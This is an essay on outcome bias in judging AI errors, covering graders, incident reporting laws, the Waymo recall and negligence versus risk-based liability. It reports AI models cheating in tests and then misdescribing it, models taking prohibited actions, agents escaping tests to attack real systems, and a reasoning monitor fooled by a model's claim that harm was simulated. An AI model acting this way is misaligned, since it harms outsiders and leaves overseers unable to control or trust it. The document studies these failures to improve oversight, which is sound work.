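Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and grading that reasoning too sometimes helps. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. A grader who saw only the actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

However, the written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, and an agent's account afterwards may be less reliable still. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked the five models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Rewarding innocent-sounding explanations could also teach a model to write them without changing what it does.

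The safest response is to base a grade mainly on actions, because reasoning that sounds honest is only weak evidence in an agent's favour. Reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat is still good evidence against it. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, though, an agent that reaches the right action through bad reasoning will pass a grade based on actions until it meets a case where the same reasoning leads it to act wrongly.

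### AI models as graders

People can't read millions of logs, so AI models do much of this grading. They seem fairly good at recognising obvious violations. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming tasks, found an AI grader highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests of the finished code improved detection only slightly. When Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline runs that their AI grader had called corrupt successes, they agreed with it about 94% to 95% of the time. That check covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the grader missed. UK AISI treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because some cheating may go undetected.

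A grader that knows the result might also let it influence the grade, as people do. Researchers test AI graders for a related fault, "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines as ignoring logical errors and looking only at whether the final result is correct. A grader with this fault would miss the errors that step-by-step grading is meant to find.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested for outcome bias in models that learn from their own past runs. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent had used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers assigned the result. A model then wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model read it and chose a tool. When the more reliable tool had failed by chance, the lesson made the next session more likely to choose the less reliable one. Adding three sentences about decision quality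 to the writing instructions reduced such choices to 7.5% of runs. These models were deciding what to do next, and might behave differently when grading someone else.

Other information can sway AI graders. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two graders checked the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had seen a false note attributed to an expert who had screened the run, and it scored the run 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how seeing an earlier score affects graders. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither warning the grader nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect. A grader's explanation may not reveal the influence. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that labels showing who wrote an answer, or when, could change an AI grader's choice without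 being mentioned in its stated reasons.

Since warnings may not work, it seems safer to hide the result and any earlier verdicts from the person or model grading the steps. This is easy if a separate program checks the result at the end. It is harder when the agent's log reveals the result, for instance because the agent ran the tests as its last step. The evaluator could then cut the log before that point and grade the earlier steps first.

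## Incident review: which errors get reported and investigated

An evaluator can hide an agent's result from whoever grades its steps. Incident reviewers rarely start without knowing the result, because most cases reach them only after someone gets hurt. For a case to reach them, people have to notice the error, report it and select it for investigation. Investigators then have to explain it, and someone has to act on the explanation. An error that caused harm is more likely to pass each of these steps.

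These advantages multiply. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 errors, 50 of which injure someone. The table follows the errors through the first three steps, using invented percentages.

| | Errors that injured someone | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes them | 50 | 9,950 |
| Somebody notices | 48 (95%) | 498 (5%) |
| Somebody reports them | 38 (80%) | 50 (10%) |
| Investigators take them up | 19 (50%) | 1 (2%) |

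Of the 20 errors that investigators examine, 19 injured someone, although 99.5% of all the errors did no harm. Even if investigators examined every harmless error reported to them, they would see only 50 of the 9,950, because nobody noticed or reported the rest.

A reporting system can also cover flaws that haven't yet caused an error. Wei and Heim distinguish an "issue", a flaw in a system, from an "incident", an event that did harm or could have. A detector that can't recognise wheelchair users has an issue from the day its developer finishes training it, but there is no incident until a wheelchair user comes near a train. Users are often the first to encounter such flaws, but some developers give them no way to report harm, and some existing forms don't ask what happened.

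### What the newspapers notice

The AI Incident Database, the public archive that counts near misses as incidents, gets most of its material from the press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. The archive's founders modelled it on aviation databases, but specialist teams investigate each aviation accident. News articles seldom contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake.

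A few incidents in the archive have been explained in detail, but most have not. After an autonomous car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published their investigations, and a researcher later used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk. The same risks would have existed if the pedestrian had stepped out of the way in time, but probably nobody would have written them down.

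Richards and colleagues therefore used the archive to study how people respond to incidents. Since 2023, its editors have marked official responses from the companies or people allegedly responsible, but only 48 incidents had a marked response. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to lead to a stronger response. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes, whose makers are often unknown, led to the strongest demands for action and new laws.

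The response also seemed to depend on who was harmed. When someone acknowledged the harm, organisations tended to get a more substantial response than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative and warn that the archive is not a representative sample. Public outcry, the other influence they describe, is also a poor guide to how often a system errs. A developer who repairs whatever causes an outcry will fix some dangerous defects but leave others in place if the people they hurt get no press coverage.

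### What the law makes developers report

A reporting law can cover errors that no journalist has heard of, because the developer may know about them. But most of the conditions that legally require a report still depend on harm.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025 for developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

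- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
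- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the rule on deception can apply before any harm has occurred, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Suppose two developers lose control of the same model in the same way, without any deception. If one developer's model injures somebody, that developer has to report the loss of control, but the other doesn't. Likewise, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt.

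New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical triggers, according to the State Senate's bill text. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which it also defines by their consequences. An error counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition leaves out near misses.

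| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a harmless error trigger a report? | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | Not unless it breaches fundamental rights rules |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days for high-risk systems, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

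Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may therefore avoid having to report them. Both states try to prevent this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify incidents.

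Basing reporting requirements on harm has practical advantages. It is usually easier to agree on whether someone died than on whether an error might have killed someone. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review every report that developers send, which would be impossible if every wrong answer from a chatbot counted. But a law could require reports of particular kinds of conduct, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission, even if the owner suffers no loss.

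SB 53 has no such trigger, so it did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, called the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

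### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic also had incidents in 2026, during a series of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, they gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone was physically hurt, and the company found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

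Anthropic had complete records of its cybersecurity evaluation runs but still took months to find some of the incidents in them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own breakout. Staff had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of runs. Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no further cases of similar severity.

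Both searches concentrated on runs in which a model might have reached the internet. That was a reasonable priority, since the owners of the affected systems needed to know quickly. But it selected runs by their potential for harm, so the searches could have missed a model that behaved just as recklessly but had no internet access.

If the test had been sealed, as Anthropic intended, there would have been no outsiders to notify and probably no independent investigation. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic identifies two problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The company had seen milder forms of both before and described them in the reports it publishes with new models. In a sealed test, the same conduct might have been covered only by a paragraph in one of those reports.

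The comparison isn't exact, because part of the error was ignoring signs that the systems were real. An ordinary simulation has no such signs, and a model that attacks the target is doing what the testers asked. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so the accident revealed a gap in its tests.

Anthropic has since built a simulation of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The first search had found six bad runs among 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 23,500. Few of those 141,000 runs can have put a model in the same position, so the lower rate alone would badly understate how dangerous that position is.

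Rerunning the models also helped distinguish their usual behaviour from luck. In one incident, a model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so a reviewer who read only the original transcript might give the model too much credit for stopping. The company concludes that the original ending "may have been a lucky outcome".

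Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed based on what they said. It attributed those claims to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Harm can therefore prompt an investigation of an error but also leave investigators less time to understand it.

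When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The monitor might have done better if it had assessed only whether the conduct would be acceptable on a real system.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The distinction matters for judging the people who set up the tests, since a misconfiguration is a different failure from a deliberate decision. It is much less useful for judging whether the model behaved well once it was online.

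### How harmless errors got Waymo off the freeway

Waymo says its construction-zone errors hurt nobody, but they still went through every step of incident review. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes the first six. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such errors followed on April 19, and the company's safety committee began reviewing all six the next day.

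Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* puts the eventual total at 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles and suspended its freeway service. It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July, Sataua reports, but on November 5 three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

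Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes, of which there were 927 in 12 months, according to a California State Assembly document. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing isn't counted, so crash reports alone would not have revealed this problem.

These errors probably got attention because they happened on public roads, where other people could see them. Potter mentions in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break had gone viral. The state also had the power to act on an "imminent hazard", a standard based on what might happen next. An equally dangerous error in a program that checks prescriptions would leave no video, and there might be no official with the power to stop it.

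The consequences of an error can affect how people classify it. In 2024, six Waymo cars took a wrong turn onto a closed road near a Highway 101 on-ramp in San Francisco and caused a traffic jam. *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos by Entering Closed Road in San Francisco* (2024), an entry in an OECD monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards, cites the disruption to explain its classification. The same wrong turn on an empty road might have disrupted nobody.

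California had good reason to restrict Waymo's cars before anyone got hurt. The three cars in November ran similar software and entered the same closure, so they are probably closer to one piece of evidence than three. But Waymo had already tried to correct the problem, and a recurrence is strong evidence that the correction didn't work. To estimate an error rate, the state would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly, and construction workers would have borne the risk while it waited for that number.

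### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

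The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, fills that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of errors and dangerous situations. Analysts remove details that could identify the reporter, warn people who can fix urgent problems, and add the account to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, handed the job of running the system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. Wei and Heim call the arrangement the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting systems that a regulator does not manage.

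People who file reports also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty, although it may still record a violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so a pilot who makes an honest mistake can lose it if the mistake leads to an accident. That seems unfair to the unlucky pilot, but it keeps near misses in a system built for learning and leaves accidents to official investigators.

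Voluntary reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors people didn't report. They are more useful for learning that a problem exists and how it arises. A similar system for AI would need to be run by an organization that can't fine the people who report. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may be reluctant to ask for reports that could make it look bad, which is another reason for someone else to run the system. An AI agent's logs can supply some of what a pilot would remember, but engineers and testers would still have to report problems that their employers might prefer to keep private.

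People also have to recognise a near miss as bad news. In 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which participants judged the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same choices in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because luck kept a serious problem from doing damage. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission simply succeeded, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

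In another of their experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risks than people who didn't, although both groups had the same information about the odds. Dillon and Tinsley thought near misses made the danger feel smaller. At NASA, for example, foam had broken off and struck space shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and engineers came to treat it largely as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and seven astronauts died.

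A near miss can be good news if it shows that a safeguard worked, as when a remote supervisor catches an error in time. If the man on the track happens to jump clear, the railway should be worried, because no safeguard worked. A near-miss report should therefore record what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. Its wording may also matter, since later work by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague suggests that people take more care when a disaster is said to have "almost happened" than when it is said not to have happened.

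### Judging the conduct first

A review board could reduce outcome bias by withholding the result until its members have judged the conduct. One way to do this has five steps:

1. A coordinator, who will not judge the case, collects the record up to the moment before the result. It includes what the system did, what its developer and operator knew, and which safeguards were in place.
2. The coordinator mixes this record with others that contain a similar error but ended harmlessly.
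3. The reviewers work separately. For each record, they write down whether there was an error, how likely it was to do harm, how bad that harm could have been, and what a careful developer or operator would have done. They can't change these answers later.
4. The coordinator reveals what happened. The reviewers may add a second judgement, but they have to name the fact they learned from the result and explain what it is evidence of.
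5. A separate group, which knows everything, decides what to repair.

Without the harmless cases, reviewers would know that every record ended badly. If three of every four records ended harmlessly, reviewers would have much less reason to assume that any given one ended badly. The harmless cases need to contain comparable errors, because if the coordinator picked them at random from ordinary use, most would contain no error and the accident would be easy to spot.

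For the Claude model that stopped its attack, reviewers would read the transcript up to just before it stopped, alongside transcripts from reruns in which it carried on. They would have to judge the conduct shared by all these runs, and could not excuse it because the original run happened to end well.

Other fields already work in a similar order. Some scientific journals accept or reject a study based on its question and methods, before the researchers have any results. Some forensic laboratories have examiners record their analysis of a fingerprint from a crime scene before they see the suspect's. Seeing the harmless cases also reminds reviewers that the outcome could have been different, and a reminder of this kind reduced outcome bias in the flood experiments. Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure on people who review AI incidents.

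Hiding the outcome from reviewers will fail if they already know it, as they will after any accident that makes the news. A board could bring in reviewers from another country or industry, but even that may not be enough for a famous case. The next best option is to tell reviewers what the risk was beforehand and have them write down how they would judge the same conduct if nothing had gone wrong.

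Hiding the result from reviewers can also hide evidence. For example, the damage to a crashed car may be the only evidence of its speed. The coordinator can then tell the reviewers the speed without telling them what the car hit. If the damage shows that a safeguard failed, the reviewers can take that into account in their second judgement, and anyone reading the file can see how much it changed their minds.

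### Too few investigators

This procedure asks investigators, whose time is scarce, to review errors that hurt nobody. That may be worthwhile because it can reveal defects sooner. Suppose a system makes 2,000 errors a year, one in 200 errors injures someone, and a single defect causes 5% of the errors. The defect then causes 100 errors a year and injures someone about once every two years. Investigators who look only at injuries would wait two years, on average, for their first sign of it. If they read 60 errors chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of seeing the defect at least once (1 − 0.95^60), and on average they would see it three times.

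Reading a random sample of errors is a much worse way to find a rare but deadly defect. If a defect caused only one of the 2,000 errors, a sample of 60 would have a 3% chance of including that error. If that kind of error usually killed someone, a death would probably reveal the defect first. A review team therefore needs to examine both a random sample and the errors that caused injuries. It also needs a way to find errors, which for AI systems usually means searching the logs with software, as Anthropic did.

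Severity is a fair way to set priorities if it means the harm an error could be expected to do. A car that enters a closed lane where people are working should be investigated before one that scratches a bumper, even if only the scratch did any damage. A death also makes it urgent to check whether the error could happen again soon, but, as Lea and colleagues argue, investigators can learn just as much from the same error when nobody dies.

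Expected severity is easier to exaggerate than actual severity, because almost any error could kill someone with enough bad luck. Investigators should base their estimates on records where they can, such as data on how often vehicles that enter construction zones hit somebody. Where they have no records, they should probably give a range and use the worst plausible figure only to decide whether to take a first look.

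### What victims are owed

A parent whose child has died wants to know what happened, not that the case is statistically unremarkable. On Kiener's view, the people who had a duty to guard against such harm owe the parent an answer even if nobody was at fault. This is a good reason to investigate every death, even when investigators don't expect to learn anything new.

The coordinator can speak to the family from the first day and pass on facts as they emerge, without telling the reviewers about the death before they have judged the conduct. The family may also know things that are missing from the logs, such as what the system told the victim an hour earlier, and the coordinator can add them to the record.

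Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. According to the New York State Senate text, that state's act also doesn't give individuals a right to sue over violations. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, but it leaves an injured person with no explanation.

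Aviation divides this work between two bodies. NASA keeps the names in near-miss reports secret, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The board has no regulatory power, so it can concentrate on causes. A similar body for serious AI accidents could publish the reviewers' judgements from before and after they learned the outcome, so a victim's family could see what difference knowing about the death made to those judgements.

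## Liability: paying for harm or paying for risk

A review board can take up an error that hurt nobody, but a civil court usually can't, because a negligence claim requires an injury or a loss. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, therefore calls luck "endemic to negligence liability". Economists tend to accept this because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Critics would rather charge people for the risks they impose, so that two equally careless companies pay the same.

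### Careless without consequences

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove four things:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- they suffered harm of a kind the law compensates;
- the defendant's carelessness caused that harm.

Suppose a railway starts using a person detector without running a test that any careful railway would have run, and the detector misses a man on the track. If he jumps clear, he may be able to show that the railway was careless, but he has no injury to claim for. If the train hits him, the railway may owe millions for the same omission. Luck also affects how much a defendant owes. *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007) gives the example of a driver unlucky enough to hit someone with an "eggshell skull". The driver generally has to pay for the whole injury, even if most people would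 only have been bruised.

Courts do exclude some kinds of luck. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, describes a case in which a tree fell on a speeding bus. The bus would not have been under the tree if the driver had kept to the speed limit, but the company escaped liability. Speeding doesn't make a bus more likely to be hit by a falling tree, so the accident was unrelated to the dangers of speeding.

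AI developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange way their system failed. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks courts should ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Developers know that AI systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, even if they can't predict the form this will take.

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts mostly reserve this rule for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. It makes careful people pay as well as careless ones, but it too applies only after harm occurs. Courts can act before harm mainly through injunctions, which order someone to stop a dangerous activity or make it safer.

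### The Hand formula

To decide whether a defendant was careless, American courts often use a formula that Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, trace to *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case that Learned Hand decided in 1947. A precaution is due if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a firm can expect half an injury a year from its AI system, like each of the 1,000 operators in the earlier example, but an injury now costs $2 million. A precaution costing $400,000 a year would cut expected injuries from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. This would prevent $800,000 of expected harm a year (0.4 × $2 million), so a firm that went without the precaution would be negligent.

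This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone got hurt. The Hand formula is a process-based standard, but courts apply it after an injury, when hindsight can distort the numbers. Suppose the precaution would have prevented only 0.1 injuries a year, a benefit worth $200,000, so the firm was right not to spend $400,000 on it. If the injury makes the jury think the danger was three times as great as it was, the precaution will seem worth $600,000, and the firm will seem negligent. The mock jurors who judged the city without bridge tenders showed how easily this can happen.

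In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin expects hindsight to be a bigger problem with AI. If a bolt shears, engineers can reconstruct the failure and work out what a competent professional would have foreseen. If a neural network fails, even its developers may be unable to explain why, so the court has little evidence besides the outcome. The burden of taking adequate care can also be hard to define. If a hospital uses a program because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, no amount of effort would let the doctors check it.

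A court can apply the Hand formula without knowing what went on inside the network. It needs to know how often the system erred, how often such errors do harm, and how much the precaution would have helped. If the developer measured these before the accident, knowledge of the accident can't have influenced the measurements.

Strict liability depends more on outcomes than any other liability rule, but it gives outcome bias the least to distort because the court doesn't have to judge how careful the firm was.

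### Why economists are willing to wait for harm

Shavell's defence of tort law rests on the fact that firms choose their precautions before they know whether they will be lucky. Under strict liability, a sensible firm will try to keep this sum as low as possible:

cost of precautions + expected damages

Without the precaution, the firm in the example can expect to pay $1 million a year in damages (0.5 × $2 million). The precaution costs $400,000 a year and reduces expected damages by $800,000, to $200,000. The firm therefore takes it, even though it would have paid no damages in about 61% of years without it. If the firm plans ahead, it responds to average damages, although what it pays in a particular year depends on luck.

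Negligence law leads to the same choice. A firm that takes the precaution is not negligent and owes nothing, so it spends $400,000 to avoid an expected $1 million in damages.

The rules differ in who bears the cost of the injuries that still happen, which averages $200,000 a year. The victims bear it under negligence law, and the firm bears it under strict liability. Suppose the AI service earns $500,000 a year before the firm pays for safety or accidents. Under negligence law, the firm buys the precaution, keeps $100,000 and continues the service, although the remaining accidents cost other people twice that. Under strict liability, it would lose $100,000 a year, so it would raise its prices or close the service. Shavell counts this as an advantage of strict liability.

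A service can be worth far more to the public than it earns for its owner. A developer who has to pay for all the harm a model does, but earns only a fraction of the value it creates, may withhold a model that people would be better off having. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favors negligence for general-purpose AI models.

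Waiting for harm also saves work. The 1,000 operators make about 100,000 errors a year and cause about 500 injuries. An authority that charged for every error would have to find and price all 100,000, while courts have to deal only with the injuries. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that an authority which examines conduct only after harm can examine it in more detail. Even so, according to estimates cited in Shavell's survey, the liability system costs a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that victims receive.

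Courts could even ignore how severe an injury happens to be without weakening a firm's incentive to take care. If injuries cost $2 million on average, a firm that pays $2 million for each one has the same reason to prevent them as a firm that pays the actual cost each time. But a victim whose injury cost $6 million would be left $4 million short.

### Firms that can't pay and injuries nobody traces

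The incentive fails if the firm expects to avoid paying some of the damages. The table shows the firm's expected annual damages under strict liability in different circumstances.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for every injury in full | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| It can pay only $500,000 per injury | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Only one injury in four is traced to it | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
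| One in four is traced, and courts multiply damages by four | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| It can pay only $500,000 per injury, and courts multiply damages by four | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

A firm won't spend $400,000 on a precaution that saves it only $200,000. If it saves so little because most injuries go untraced, courts can restore the incentive by dividing the damages by the chance of being caught. When one injury in four is traced, the firm pays $8 million for a $2 million injury, which makes up for the three others it paid nothing for. Shavell thinks damages larger than the harm are justified mainly in cases like this, such as when a company dumps toxic waste at night.

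Multiplying damages has no effect on a firm that couldn't pay the original amount. It can also raise damages beyond what a firm can pay. If a firm could afford $2 million per injury but not $8 million, its saving would stay at $200,000 however large the award.

Negligence law works slightly better than strict liability when firms are short of money. Suppose a firm can pay only $900,000 per injury. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it $360,000 (0.4 × $900,000), which is less than the precaution costs. Under negligence law, a firm that takes the precaution isn't liable even for the injuries that still happen, so it saves $450,000 (0.5 × $900,000), enough for it to take the precaution. If the firm can pay only $500,000 per injury, it won't take the precaution under either rule.

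Another remedy is to make a richer party pay. Employers are liable for much of the harm their employees do, which gives employers a reason to train and supervise their staff. AI systems have no money of their own, so Lior would apply the same principle by holding liable whoever was best placed to control the system.

### A glance at a shop window

Even if every firm could pay and courts traced every injury, the system might still be unfair. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each look away from the road for a moment on the same shopping street to read about a shoe sale. Fortune drives on without incident. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

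Such lapses are very common. Keating cites a 1970 American government study which found that even a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. Nearly all of us, like Fortune, usually make these errors without hurting anyone.

The debate about moral luck was mostly about blame, and someone could think Fate and Fortune equally blameworthy but still want Fate to pay because Hurt needs the money. But Hurt would get the same money if Fortune paid half. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects that luck produces "dissimilar liability for similar wrongs", and that victims are treated unequally too. If a careful driver had hit Hurt, his injuries would have been the same, but he would have received nothing under negligence law.

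Liability insurance already removes much of the difference between the drivers. If both have it, both pay premiums, and the insurer compensates Hurt. But a driver without enough cover still faces ruin, and Waldron questions whether the underlying liability is fair.

Keating would reduce the role of luck by making organisations strictly liable for the accidents their activities cause. A delivery company with thousands of drivers can be sure that some of them will look away at the wrong moment. Negligence law holds whoever happened to be driving responsible for each accident, but the accidents are a predictable result of the whole business. If the company pays, it can treat them as a running cost, and drivers don't go bankrupt because they briefly looked away.

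This argument applies well to AI systems that rely on a person to catch their errors. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin doesn't deny that the driver was distracted, but points out that people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours lose concentration. A company that designs a job this way can expect some of its safety drivers to fail, even if it can't tell which ones.

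### Charging for the risk itself

A more radical answer is to make both Fate and Fortune pay for looking away. Schroeder's *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990) is the best-known source of this idea. Schroeder advocates a pool that people pay into according to the risk they create, and that anyone who gets hurt can draw on.

Suppose 1,000 firms like the one in the example joined such a pool. Each would pay $1 million a year without the precaution or $200,000 with it. The precaution would save each firm $800,000 a year, as under full strict liability, but a firm's payment would no longer depend on whether it happened to injure anybody. If none took the precaution, the pool would collect $1 billion a year and pay for about 500 injuries at $2 million each.

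The philosopher David McCarthy has developed a moral theory that could support this. Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that, under this theory, we each have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, and anyone who does so owes us compensation for the risk. One way to compensate us is to pay the expected cost immediately, for example $10 for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. Another is to guarantee payment for the harm if it happens. In theory the guarantee cancels out the risk, so it compensates even people who are never harmed.

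On this view, ordinary tort law already compensates people for risk by guaranteeing them payment if they are injured. But the guarantee is worth less if the firm can't pay in full. A firm that can pay only $500,000 towards a $2 million injury has covered a quarter of the risk.

Paying for a risk immediately makes most sense when money paid after the harm would come too late to compensate for it. In one of McCarthy's examples, scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor named Jones to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops the cancer years later, no sum can make up for her death. But she might have accepted the small extra risk beforehand for a reasonable payment, so it seems better to pay her now.

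For most accidents, though, immediate payment would be a poor way to help anyone. If the firm's system runs a million times a year, the expected harm is about $1 per use. Sending each user a dollar would cost more than a dollar in administration, and anyone who then got hurt would be $1,999,999 short. A pool is much better for victims because firms pay into it according to risk and the money goes to people according to their need.

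The bigger difficulty is estimating the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that this is often extremely hard, whereas a court can usually measure an injury from medical bills and lost earnings. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry adds that the risk depends on how we classify the act. Someone who points a revolver at another person in a game of Russian roulette and pulls the trigger seems to impose a one-in-six risk of death. But if the chamber was empty, a person who knew where the bullet was would have put the risk at zero. Similarly, a detector's risk may be low across a whole railway but high at one dark station. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence at the time. That answers the philosophical worry, but a court would still have to estimate that risk.

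Others object that a risk that comes to nothing wrongs no one. Perry argues that risk is not a form of harm. Arthur Ripstein argues that if liability were for risk, nobody could explain why the victim's loss should determine the damages. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that risk isn't harm but think that imposing it can still be wrong. The man who jumped clear of the train seems to have a grievance against the railway that skipped its test, but it is less obvious that he should receive compensation for it.

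### Paying a share when the cause is uncertain

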